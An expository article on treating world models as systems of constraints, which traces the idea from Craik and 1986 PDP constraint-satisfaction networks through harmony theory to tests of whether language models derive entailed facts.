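# World Models as Systems of Constraints: The Account and the Tests of Neural Networks

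## World models, constraints and heuristics: the basic ideas

A world model is an internal model of some part of the world that a person, an animal or a machine can use to work out what will happen, or what must be true, without observing it directly. The term is common in artificial intelligence, where researchers disagree about whether neural networks acquire world models when trained only to predict data. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what the term means, since a network that has a world model on one definition may lack one on another. One of the less familiar definitions treats a world model as a set of constraints, which are relations that limit which facts can be true together and that jointly yield conclusions nobody supplied. This account has no single founding text. Parts of it appear in cognitive science, online writing about how to reason, and machine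 learning, and the writers do not all cite one another.

### Networks that predict

A neural network is a computer program made of many small units of arithmetic. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own numbers, called weights, and puts out a single number (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). A training algorithm sets the weights. It compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Because the network's makers never wrote down the rules it follows, people have to study it to find out what it has learned.

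A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and its makers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

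The basic training of such a model is next-token prediction. At each position in the training text, the algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The model picks up knowledge as a by-product. Some arithmetic helps it predict the end of "The square root of 4 is", and Jurafsky and Martin give a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies from which a model can learn that all three are flowers. But the training score is computed one token at a time and doesn't measure whether answers to different questions are compatible, so any agreement among a trained model's answers has to come about indirectly.

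A network's internal activity is the many intermediate numbers it computes between the input and the prediction. Northeastern's *Understanding Transformer Internals*, a tutorial on the design that most language models use, describes three phases. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then mixes and transforms the vectors, and a last step turns the final vectors into predictions, such as "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". Unlike the weights, which are fixed once training is over, the activity differs for each input. Roughly, then, the weights have to encode any rule that always holds in a domain, unless the rule is given in the input, and the activity has to encode the domain's current state.

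### Craik's small-scale model

Accounts of the idea usually start with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works by modelling. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will bear a train before building it, by translating the bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasoning from those to further symbols, and translating the result back into a prediction about the bridge. Craik hypothesised that the nervous system does something similar with patterns of excitation, and that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives before acting.

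Craik defines a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. The model need not look like the process. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers, and it worked because it combined oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely followed the tide's level.

A few lines in the same chapter come close to the constraint account. Craik considered three neural patterns whose interactions amount to A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. He observed that the patterns cannot all stay excited together, and that inconsistency in such a mechanism is this clash. These lines are weak grounds for calling him the founder of the account, since he was offering a hypothesis, called the physiological evidence for it "scanty", and did not use the phrase "world model" in the chapter.

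AI researchers took up the idea of world models early and then nearly dropped it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes the hand-built models of toy blocks in the late 1960s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's conclusion by the late 1980s that "the world is its own best model", and the revival that came with neural networks. Over this history, the term "world model" acquired several meanings.

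Psychologists usually use the term "mental model" and are interested in how people reason. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the subject, cites an early statement of the idea by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of what the premises assert and then perceives in it "relations not explicitly mentioned in the premisses".

Engineers who build agents (programs that choose actions) generally use "world model" to mean a trained simulator that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes it this way but warns that the term's meaning varies between research communities. In computer vision, for example, it often means a program that generates video. The best-known early example of such a simulator in deep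 learning is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), where the agent consists of a large network that learns to predict the environment and a small controller that learns to act using that network. The designers build this kind of world model into the agent, so nobody has to search for it.

Researchers who study the internals of trained networks use "world model" to mean something they have to look for inside a network. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) ask whether a network's internal activity contains a simplified image of the world that produced its data. Experimenters look for this image with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. A simulator of Ha and Schmidhuber's kind is itself a network, and Li and colleagues point out that it does not necessarily contain a world model in this sense.

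From here on, "world model" means whatever inside a system lets it answer questions about a domain by using the domain's structure. This is close to what Li and colleagues are looking for, but it leaves open whether a world model must be an image of the world. The definition also covers agents' simulators when the question is what they have learned. Some of the ideas come from psychology, but how people reason is a separate subject.

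### Four people in four seats

A small puzzle is enough to introduce the vocabulary of constraints. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev sit in a row of four seats, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, one person to a seat. There are three clues:

1. Ben sits in seat 2.
2. Ana sits in the next seat to the right of Ben.
3. Cleo sits next to Ana.

In computer science this is a constraint satisfaction problem, which Knuth (2025), in *The Art of Computer Programming*, defines by its variables, their domains and its constraints. Here the variables are the four people, and each has a domain of possible values, seats 1 to 4. Each constraint marks some combinations of values as compatible and the others as incompatible. Clue 2, for instance, allows three of the sixteen ways of pairing a seat for Ben with a seat for Ana. Solving the problem means giving every variable a value without breaking any constraint.

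"One person to a seat" is also a constraint, but it is easy to forget because it seems too obvious to state. A similar constraint comes up in a puzzle Knuth discusses from a British television show, in which contestants had to place eight lettered disks on eight circles so that consecutive letters were never adjacent. The seventeen adjacency constraints do not obviously rule out using one disk twice, so Knuth adds a constraint that all eight values differ.

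Without the clues there are 24 possible seatings. Clue 1 leaves six of them, clue 2 leaves two, and clue 3 leaves one. A solver can find the answer without listing all 24. Ben has seat 2, so Ana has seat 3. Clue 3 relates Cleo's seat to Ana's, so it is of little use until Ana's seat is known. With Ana in seat 3, Cleo must be in seat 2 or seat 4, and Ben has seat 2, so Cleo is in seat 4. Dev, whom no clue mentions, gets seat 1.

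Constraint propagation uses constraints and known facts to infer further facts, then uses those to infer more. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) describes how programs do this by elimination. A solver removes every value that a constraint rules out, and treats a variable as "forced" when only one value remains. The order of inference matters because some facts are several rounds away from the clues. Researchers have recently begun to count these rounds and call the number a fact's proof depth.

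A fact is entailed when it holds in every arrangement that fits the known facts and the constraints. Without clue 3, two seatings are possible. Ana has seat 3 in both, so Ana's seat is still entailed, but Cleo has seat 4 in one and seat 1 in the other, so Cleo's seat is no longer entailed. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) applies the same definition to worlds that a network can learn. If a step left from position 2 leads to position 1, and left and right always undo each other, then a step right from position 1 must lead to position 2. This step is entailed even if nobody has observed it, because every world that fits the observation and the constraint contains it.

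A set of constraints can entail a conclusion that a particular method of propagation fails to reach. Suppose the only clues were that Cleo and Dev each sit at an end of the row. Ana then cannot sit at an end, because the two of them fill both. But a solver who compares people only two at a time will never find this out, because Ana in seat 1 is compatible with Cleo in seat 4 and with Dev in seat 4. The conflict appears only when the solver considers all three together. This problem is well known in constraint programming, and Rossi and colleagues note that special procedures for rules like "all different" can eliminate more possibilities than a collection of smaller rules can. So a system might hold every relevant constraint and still miss some of what follows from them. A wrong answer alone is therefore not evidence that the system lacks a constraint, since the fault may lie in its propagation.

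Many real constraints are also soft, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. If clue 3 read "Cleo usually sits next to Ana", Cleo would probably be in seat 4, but a strong enough reason to seat Cleo elsewhere could outweigh the clue. Programmers use soft constraints to express preferences, often because a practical problem has no solution that satisfies every demand.

### The same answers from rules of thumb

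Now imagine someone who has practised on 24 versions of the puzzle. The four people swap parts from one version to the next, but the person in clue 1 always sits in seat 2. This solver has noticed that the person first mentioned in clue 2 sits in seat 3, the person first mentioned in clue 3 sits in seat 4, and the remaining person sits in seat 1. These rules give the right answer in all 24 versions. They are heuristics, local rules that work in many familiar cases but do not follow from the structure of the domain.

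If we then move Ben to seat 1 and keep the other clues the same, propagation puts Ana in seat 2, Cleo in seat 3 and Dev in seat 4. The memorised rules still put them in seats 3, 4 and 1, so all three answers are wrong, and Dev is in Ben's seat. The answers are no longer coherent, meaning that they can't all be true of the same seating. No accuracy test on the 24 practice puzzles could have distinguished the two solvers.

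A similar failure comes up in online discussions of how to tell a good explanation from a loose one. LessWrong's *Gears-Level*, an entry on a forum about reasoning, calls a model "well-constrained" if it is hard to imagine one variable being different while all the others stay the same. The solver who uses the constraints has to move everybody when Ben moves, while the solver with the three rules can move Ben and leave everyone else in place.

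Networks have failed in this way. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions partly by whether there was a ruler in the picture, because malignant lesions in its training set were more often photographed with one. Another network played the video game Breakout with apparent skill, but its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels. Both cases show what a heuristic is and how it fails, but they predate today's large language models and do not settle what current systems have learned.

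A long enough list of heuristics can cover any finite set of questions. At the extreme, it becomes a lookup table. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a stored list of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. Philosophers discuss a larger version called Blockhead, an imaginary machine with a stored reply to anything a person might say. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) contrast language models with Blockhead. They argue that language models do more than look up answers, but they treat lookup as the explanation that evidence has to rule out.

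Many kinds of model fall between a table and a full simulator. Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who sorts models by the questions they can help to answer. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can also show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. How far along such a scale a system must be to have a world model is partly a matter of definition, and people have chosen different definitions.

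On the constraint view, a system has a world model when it holds constraints that fit together and yield conclusions it was never given. On the representation view, it has one when its internal activity represents the full state of the domain at a given moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. On the sceptical view, networks learn many local heuristics that produce good answers in familiar cases but do not form a world model.

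## The original account: networks that satisfy many constraints at once

*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, published in 1986 by Rumelhart, Smolensky and two colleagues, gave the fullest early statement of the idea that a network can hold its knowledge as constraints. The paper set out to explain an older notion from psychology, the schema, which is a piece of general knowledge, such as about kitchens or restaurants, that lets a person fill in details nobody has mentioned. Earlier theorists had programmed schemas as data structures with slots and default values, which turned out to be too rigid. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, an approach that explains thought by the joint activity of many simple units. The paper argued that such a network stores only the strengths of its connections, not schemas, and that something like a schema appears when the network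 interprets an input.

The chapter describes schemas as roughly like models of the outside world, but it uses the phrase "model of the world" only for a network that predicts the results of actions, and it wasn't meant to define a world model. It belongs to the history of the constraint account because it describes a mechanism that satisfies many small constraints at once and so reaches conclusions nobody supplied.

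### How a network settles

Each unit in such a network stands for a hypothesis, for example that a room contains an oven. Its activation runs from 0 (rejected) to 1 (accepted). Each connection stands for a soft constraint between two hypotheses. Its weight is positive if one hypothesis usually holds when the other does and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Stronger constraints have weights that are larger in magnitude. Outside evidence enters as extra input to particular units. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the four authors, seems to have been the first to sketch the idea, in 1977, according to *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a handbook chapter that comes with programs for running these networks.

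The network changes one unit at a time, in random order. The unit's net input is the sum of everything that reaches it:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + eᵢ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and eᵢ is the input to unit i from outside the network. If the net input is positive, the unit's activation goes up by netᵢ(1 − aᵢ), which moves it towards 1. Otherwise the activation changes by netᵢaᵢ, which lowers it towards 0 or leaves it unchanged. The handbook's program cuts short any step that would go past 0 or 1. The network has settled when no unit's activation changes any more.

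To measure how well a state satisfies the constraints, Rumelhart and colleagues use a quantity they call goodness of fit, G:

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ eᵢaᵢ

The first sum counts each pair of units once. Two fully active units add the weight between them to G, so G rises when compatible hypotheses are active together and falls when rival hypotheses are.

Settling raises G even though no unit computes it. The physicist John Hopfield showed this in 1982 using the negative of G, which he called energy, and such networks are now called Hopfield networks. If every other unit stays fixed, G is a linear function of aᵢ with slope netᵢ, so changing aᵢ by Δ changes G by netᵢ × Δ. The update rule gives Δ the same sign as netᵢ or makes it zero, so this product is never negative. Because the activations have limits, G can't rise forever, and the network ends in a state where no change to a single unit can raise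 G.

The result depends on two conditions. One is that the weights are symmetric, meaning that the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. Each pair of units has only one term in G, so the same weight has to apply in both directions. Suppose instead that unit A excites unit B, B inhibits A, and A also has some input from outside. A comes on and turns B on, B turns A off, B goes off without A's support, and A comes on again, so the network never settles.

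The other condition is that only one unit changes at a time. The handbook gives the example of two units that strongly inhibit each other and each have a small positive input. If both update together, both come on. Each then receives strong inhibition, so both go off, and the cycle repeats. If they take turns, whichever comes on first keeps the other off. (Updating all the units together can also work if each step is very small.)

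### The Necker cube

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see as facing either of two ways. Rumelhart and colleagues built a network of 16 units for it, in two groups of eight, one for each way of seeing the cube. Each unit stands for a hypothesis about one corner of the drawing, such as "this is the lower left corner of the front face".

Each unit has positive connections to its three neighbours, the units in its own group for the corners joined to its corner by an edge. It also has negative connections to two units in the other group. One represents a different interpretation of the same corner of the drawing, and the other assigns the same position on the cube to a different corner.

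In this network, two active rivals exactly cancel three active neighbours. Weights of +2 for neighbours and −3 for rivals have this property, and an outside input of 0.5 to each unit keeps the arithmetic simple. Each group has 12 positive connections, one for each edge of the cube, which makes 24 in total. Another 16 negative connections link the two groups.

| State | Positive connections between active units | Negative connections between active units | Active units | G |
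|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One full interpretation | 12 | 0 | 8 | 24 + 4 = 28 |
| Upper half of one, lower half of the other | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| All units on | 24 | 16 | 16 | 48 − 48 + 8 = 8 |

With every unit off at the start, the first unit to update receives only its outside input, and its activation goes to 0.5. If a neighbour updates next, its net input is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its activation goes to 1. If a rival updates next, its net input is −3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, and it stays off. Once one whole group is on, each of its units has a net input of 3 × 2 + 0.5 = 6.5, while each unit in the other group has 2 × (−3) + 0.5 = −5.5. The rivals stay off even though they receive as much input from the drawing as the active units do.

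The network's sixteen units have 65,536 possible on-off states. With weak input, the network almost always ended in one of the two full interpretations. With strong input, it occasionally ended in a third state, an impossible cube with two front faces, in which half the active units come from each group. With the weights above, this state scores only 20, but every active unit in it has two active neighbours and no active rivals, so switching any one unit cannot raise the score. Hopfield's result guarantees only that the network reaches a local peak like this one, not the highest peak.

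Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine, a related network, uses randomness to escape such traps. A unit turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−net/T)), where T is the temperature, so it sometimes makes a change that lowers G. After a long enough run at a fixed temperature, state 1 is e^((G₁ − G₂)/T) times as likely as state 2. For the cube, a full interpretation is about 7 times as likely as one particular half-and-half state at T = 4, and about 3,000 times as likely at T = 1. Lowering the temperature slowly lets the network leave low peaks early on and makes it likely to finish on a high one.

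Settling differs from the elimination that solved the puzzle of the four seats. Elimination leaves a question open when the clues don't determine the answer, but a settling network reaches an answer anyway. The plain drawing of the cube fits both interpretations equally well, and the network still ends up with one of them, depending on which units happened to update first. If further evidence fixes one corner as part of the front face, the constraints determine the other seven corners, so only one full interpretation remains.

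### Rooms and their likely contents

The network for rooms deals with looser knowledge. Rumelhart and colleagues chose 40 descriptors, including "oven", "sofa", "telephone" and five sizes from very small to very large. They asked two people to imagine an office and say which descriptors applied to it, then did the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom. They repeated this until they had 16 descriptions of each type of room, 80 in all. The network has one unit for each descriptor. The researchers calculated its weights directly from the descriptions instead of training it, and they adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points. The network is therefore an illustration and provides no evidence about what training would produce.

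The weight between two descriptors is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

w = ln [ (P(both) × P(neither)) / (P(only the first) × P(only the second)) ]

Suppose, using invented counts, that 14 of the 80 rooms had both a stove and a sink, 60 had neither, 2 had only a stove and 4 had only a sink. The weight would be ln[(14 × 60) / (2 × 4)] = ln 105, or about 4.7. If 1 room had both a bathtub and a telephone, 25 had neither, 15 had only a bathtub and 39 had only a telephone, the weight would be ln[(1 × 25) / (15 × 39)], or about −3.2. Descriptors that occur independently get a weight of zero. Each unit also has a bias, a constant input equal to the log of the odds that its descriptor applies. Since 16 of the 80 rooms have a stove, the stove unit's bias is ln(16/64), or about −1.4, so the unit tends to stay off without other evidence.

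Each run began with one descriptor fixed on, along with "ceiling" to mark the subject as a room, and the network was then left to settle. With "oven" fixed, it turned on "sink" and "refrigerator", then "small", then "toaster" and "coffeepot". The final state also included walls, a window, a telephone, a clock, a coffee cup, drapes, a stove and a cupboard. Fixing "desk", "bathtub", "sofa" or "bed" led to a typical office, bathroom, living room or bedroom. The 40 units have about a trillion possible on-off states, but from a single descriptor the network settled into only these five.

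The network can also settle on rooms other than the five. With "bed" and "sofa" both fixed, it settled on what the authors call a large, fancy bedroom, with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The usual bedroom in this network is medium-sized, so adding a sofa changed the size as well as the furniture. Smaller groups of descriptors also go together. The default office has no window, but if the input includes either a window or drapes, turning on the other raises G.

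None of this follows from an oven the way Dev's seat followed from the clues. The telephone is only a likely default, because soft constraints rank arrangements without ruling any out. If someone fixes "oven" on and "telephone" off, the telephone stays off and the state has a lower G than the default. The closest thing to a strict rule here is the mutual inhibition among the five sizes, which nearly prevents a room from being both small and very large.

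On the constraint view, the room network has a world model if its conclusions only need to be likely, not certain. It holds constraints that fit together, and it reaches conclusions about a particular room beyond what it was given, though its world is very small. The network would also do rather well on the representation view, because after it settles, its activity describes the room one descriptor at a time. It therefore can't be used to decide between the two views.

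A more practical limitation is that each descriptor has a single unit, so the network cannot represent two chairs in one room. The paper suggests giving a larger network several sets of units, one for each role a chair might play. Any domain where the constraints concern relations between individuals, as they did in the seating puzzle, would need something similar.

### Harmony theory: soft constraints with one right answer

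In the same year Smolensky showed that a network of soft constraints can also reach conclusions that must be true. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, calls his version harmony theory. It divides the units into features, which describe the situation, and "knowledge atoms", each of which stands for a combination of feature values that occurs in the domain. An atom raises the network's harmony, his counterpart to G, when it is active and its pattern matches the features well. Its contribution is its strength multiplied by

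(agreements − disagreements) / (number of features it covers) − κ

where κ sets how close the match has to be.

Smolensky tried this on a circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. The network has to infer how the current and voltages change when, for example, the second resistance goes up while the first resistance and the battery voltage stay the same. Seven quantities can each go up, go down or stay the same, and 14 binary features encode these changes. Five equations constrain the quantities: Ohm's law applied three times, Kirchhoff's law for the voltages, and the rule for adding resistances. Each equation permits 13 combinations of changes, and the network has one atom for each combination, or 65 in total.

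Smolensky gave all the atoms a strength of 1 and raised κ to 0.75 during the run. At that value, the right answer matches one atom for each of the five equations and scores 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. An answer that breaks one equation can match at most four atoms exactly, for a score of 1. Near misses add nothing, because an atom that covers six features and disagrees with the answer on one of them would contribute 4/6 − 0.75, which is slightly below zero. So whenever a question has a unique correct answer, that answer has the highest harmony. The network settles with gradually decreasing randomness, like a Boltzmann machine, and it found the correct answer on 28 of 30 trials.

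The answer to this question follows from the circuit laws. The total resistance goes up, so the current goes down, so the voltage across the first resistor goes down, and the voltage across the second must go up to make up the total. When Smolensky averaged the 30 runs, the four quantities reached their final values in this same order, although the network contains no instruction to reason step by step. In this process, called constraint propagation, the quantities closest to the given facts settle first and then help to fix the next ones, so a fact that takes more steps to derive also takes longer to settle.

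If the given facts don't determine a unique answer, several states share the highest harmony and the network settles into one of them. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer had to be true. If the facts contradict each other, the network searches for the answer that breaks the fewest laws, which is arguably more useful than a logic in which anything follows from a contradiction.

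Smolensky later argued more generally, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), that satisfying soft constraints can produce an ability that hard rules describe accurately, even though actual performance departs from those rules. The circuit network, which failed in two of 30 trials, fits this description. But Smolensky put the laws into the atoms himself. The original paper also includes a learning procedure and a proof that it arrives at suitable strengths for the atoms, though Smolensky had not yet simulated his account of how a physics student might acquire such a network.

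### A second network as a model of the world

Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge that a network that settles into one state and stays there can't do much by itself, so they add a second network. The first takes in the present situation and settles on an action. The second, which they call a mental model or a model of the world, takes in the action and settles on a prediction of what the situation will be afterwards. If the prediction replaces the real input to the first network, the two networks can run through a series of imagined actions and results. Rumelhart and colleagues call this a mental simulation. The arrangement is a forerunner of Ha and Schmidhuber's pairing of a predicting network with a controller.

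To demonstrate it, they built a network of 67 units that plays tic-tac-toe. Eighteen units describe the board, nine for each player's pieces, and nine more stand for the possible moves. The remaining 40 detect patterns along the eight lines of three squares. Each line has five detectors, one each for an empty line, one friendly piece, one enemy piece, two friendly pieces and two enemy pieces. The two-piece detectors strongly excite the move that fills the line, so the network usually completes its own lines and blocks the opponent's. The other detectors have weaker effects. A piece on a square strongly inhibits any move to that square, and the move units inhibit one another so that one of them prevails.

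The model of the world is a copy of this network with the two players' pieces swapped, so that it predicts the opponent's reply. When connected, the two networks played out a whole game without outside input. In the game shown in the chapter, the imagined opponent makes a mistake in its first reply and loses.

The demonstration works, but it is entirely hand-wired, and much of the wiring is heuristic. Blocking two in a line is good strategy in tic-tac-toe, but it isn't a rule of the game, as the ban on moving to an occupied square is. The prediction is also uncertain, because a real opponent may reply differently. The second network extends the account by applying constraints over time. Predicting the next position on a board is the same operation here as filling in the rest of a room, since in both cases a network completes a partial description.

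### Reasoning with pencil and paper

Rumelhart and colleagues had to explain how people can do logic and mathematics if they think by settling, which isn't logic. They answered that people turn hard problems into easy ones by writing things down. Few people can see the product of 343 and 822 at a glance, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can write one number above the other and see that a 6 goes under the 3 and the 2. The written 6 then prompts the next step. People do each step by recognising a pattern, and the paper holds the result for the next one.

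With practice, people can imagine a drawing instead of making one on paper. Given that all A are B and no C are B, a person can picture a circle for A inside a circle for B, with a circle for C outside both, and see that no A are C. On this view, the person is using a skill that began with real drawings. The authors call these ideas highly speculative and concede that inventing a new notation may take a kind of abstract thought that their account leaves out.

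In the original account, a single act of settling, guessed to take a person a few tenths of a second, is supposed to yield an interpretation. Longer chains of inference take several such acts, often with something written down in between. On this account, a network that fails at a long deduction in one go might still hold the relevant constraints.

### From settling networks to language models

A language model makes each prediction by passing activity through its layers once, from first to last, instead of settling in this way. Later layers send nothing back to earlier ones, each layer usually has its own weights, and those weights need not be symmetric. Hopfield's result doesn't cover such a network, so it gives no reason to expect a quantity like G to increase between the input and the prediction. In the usual design, later words also don't change the activity at earlier words, whereas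 any unit in the cube network could still change in response to activity elsewhere.

A language model could still combine many constraints. Each layer could carry out something like one round of settling, though a fixed number of layers would allow only a fixed number of rounds for each token. Feeding each new token back into the model is more like the written multiplication than like settling, and it raises the separate question of what written reasoning contributes.

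Some psychologists see language models as a chance to revive the older theories. Jacobs and MacDonald (2024), in *Constraint satisfaction in large language models*, recall that many theories in the late twentieth century described understanding a sentence as the continuous interaction of many sources of information. These theories were hard to turn into exact predictions because the constraints were numerous and their importance varied with context. Connectionist models (networks of the PDP kind) suited the idea, but researchers lacked the computing power and large collections of text to use them properly. Language models remove both obstacles. Jacobs and MacDonald take ambiguous words as their test case, since choosing between two senses of "bank", for example, means weighing grammar, topic and neighbouring words together. They review this way of studying how people understand language,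 and warn that researchers still don't fully know how either people or models combine such information. They argue that the models are useful for testing the theories, which doesn't require the models to settle.

There is a more exact link, which concerns attention, the operation by which a language model brings information from other positions in the text to the current one. Attention compares a vector for the current position, called the query, with a vector for each available position, called a key. It turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average a further set of vectors, called values. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a modern kind of Hopfield network has an update rule of the same form. The network stores vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, and its state is another vector, q. One update replaces q with

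Σ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(β xᵢ · q)

and β is a positive number that controls how strongly the best match dominates. This update never raises the energy

E(q) = ½ q · q − (1/β) ln Σ exp(β xᵢ · q)

so repeating it makes the network settle, often close to one of the stored vectors. If the keys are the stored vectors and the query is the state, the weights pᵢ are exactly the weights that attention computes.

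An attention layer performs only one update, but the network may need several to retrieve a stored vector. Suppose the network stores (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 5, and starts at (0.6, 0.4). Its state is about (0.73, 0.27) after one update, (0.91, 0.09) after two and (0.98, 0.02) after three, as it approaches the first stored vector. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update comes very close to the final state when the stored vectors are far enough apart, but nothing guarantees this for every layer of a trained model. Attention also averages the values rather than the keys, so its output need not be the next state of the query. The next layer does not continue the same retrieval, because it uses different keys and other operations come in between.

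The larger difference is in what the two kinds of network store. The room network's weights hold general knowledge, such as the tendency of ovens to occur with refrigerators, and the same weights apply to every room. In the network linked to attention, the stored vectors come from the text the model is reading, and the energy depends on how well the query matches them. A model could retrieve perfectly from its context and still give contradictory answers about the world.

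## The account today: deriving new facts from constraints

The constraint account is now about what a system can work out, by settling or by any other process. A system models a domain to the extent that its constraints, together with the facts it has seen, determine facts it has not seen. Detkov and Thomson come closest to this formulation when they describe understanding as learning constraints and propagating their consequences.

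### What follows from observations and constraints

Let D be the facts a system has observed and C its constraints, and call each complete description of the domain that fits both a possible world. The entailed facts then form a set:

Cn(D, C) = { f : f holds in every world that fits both D and C }

Cn is short for "consequences". The set always includes D, and everything else in it comes from the constraints. A new constraint can only rule worlds out, so adding one never makes the set of consequences smaller. If D and C contradict each other, no world fits both and every statement counts as entailed, so the account has to treat a contradiction as a failure.

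Suppose every row and every column of a nine-cell grid must contain the numbers 1, 2 and 3. There are 19,683 ways to fill the cells with these numbers, but only 12 obey the constraint. If someone has seen three of the numbers in a grid, and only one of the 12 grids matches them, then the other six numbers are entailed.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 (seen) | 2 (seen) | 3 (round 1) |
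| Row 2 | 2 (seen) | 3 (round 3) | 1 (round 2) |
| Row 3 | 3 (round 1) | 1 (round 2) | 2 (round 3) |

A solver can find them with one rule: if a cell's row and column already contain two different numbers between them, the cell takes the third. The table shows the round in which this rule first reaches each cell. Adding a second rule, that a number goes in the only place left for it, would change the rounds. Columns 1 and 2 already have a 2 each, so the 2 in row 3 has to go in column 3, and the solver would fill that cell in round 1 instead of round 3. Proof depth is therefore only meaningful for a fixed set of rules, which is how Detkov and Thomson define it.

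Under this account, a system must meet three requirements. Its answers must agree with one another and with the constraints, it must draw consequences from what it has seen, and it must draw further consequences from those. Someone who memorises the three numbers and leaves the other cells blank meets only the first requirement. Someone who fills in the two corners from round 1 and then stops meets the second but not the third.

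A person can also get more answers right while giving answers that don't agree with each other. Someone who writes 3 in every empty cell gets three of the six right, one more than the person who stopped after the corners. But row 3 is then 3, 3, 3, so the answers can't all be true of any permitted grid. This person would still rank higher on a test that counts right answers one at a time.

### Why the data have to stay fixed

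A lookup table can match every observed fact. But it has no constraints, so Cn(D, C) contains only D and its trivial logical consequences, and the table has no entry for the middle cell until somebody adds one. If an experimenter shows a system more of the domain before asking about that cell, a right answer may just come from the new data. If the data stay fixed and, together with the constraints, entail the answer, a system that reliably gets it right must have some structure that derives it.

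That structure can greatly reduce the number of facts that need to be stored. On a 12-hour clock, all 144 possible sums of hours follow from 12 facts, such as "one hour after 9 is 10", and two constraints: adding zero changes nothing, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. On a 113-hour clock, 113 such facts and the same two constraints would give all 12,769 sums.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, contrast two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. They argue that which program better understands falling objects depends on whether understanding consists in performance or performance is only evidence of understanding, and they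 leave that question open.

The constraint account favours EQUATION for a reason that someone could check. EQUATION gives answers for times that nobody has measured. With only g changed, it also gives answers for the Moon, whereas someone would have to measure LOOK-UP's entries again. Chen and colleagues mention James Woodward's philosophical view that understanding comes down to answering such "What if things had been different?" questions.

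LOOK-UP could estimate the missing distances quite well from neighbouring entries. These estimates rely on a constraint, that distance changes smoothly with time, so the improved table has a little structure. On this account, having a world model is a matter of degree, and the table now has one to a small degree. Because a table can estimate in this way, the most informative test questions are the ones where a guess from similar cases would be wrong.

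### Three tests for a connected model

The writer Valentine described much the same property without any formalism in *Gears in understanding* (2017), a post on LessWrong. The name comes from a closed box with a gear sticking out at each end. When you turn one gear, the other could go either way as far as you know. Once you open the box and see how the gears interlock, only one direction is possible, and if people tell you otherwise, either they are wrong or your model is. Valentine gives three tests for how "Gears-like" a model is:

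1. If the model makes a prediction and the prediction fails, how much else can you infer from the failure?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one variable is different?
3. If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out again?

A pupil might add 25 and 18 and carry the 1 only because the teacher said to. If the pupil then counts out 25 tokens and 18 more, and the total isn't 43, the pupil can conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens. Someone who knows why the method works would be very confident that there was a mistake in the adding or the counting. The pupil can also easily imagine a world where the method works without carrying. If the pupil forgot the instruction, they would be stuck, but someone who sees that 5 and 8 make three ones and another ten would have to put that ten somewhere, and so would reinvent carrying.

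Readers complained in the replies that Valentine had never defined the property. One couldn't tell whether it meant predicting a single outcome, containing every causal step, or something else, and Valentine admitted to having no precise definition. Another objected that the post never explains why the three tests should go together. LessWrong's entry on the term also warns that the tests do not fully define it.

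The formal statement partly answers these complaints, at least for strict constraints. If a fact in Cn(D, C) is false, something in D or C must be false too, so a failed prediction is informative. Whether one variable could differ alone depends on whether its value is entailed, and whether you could work it out again depends on whether you can derive it.

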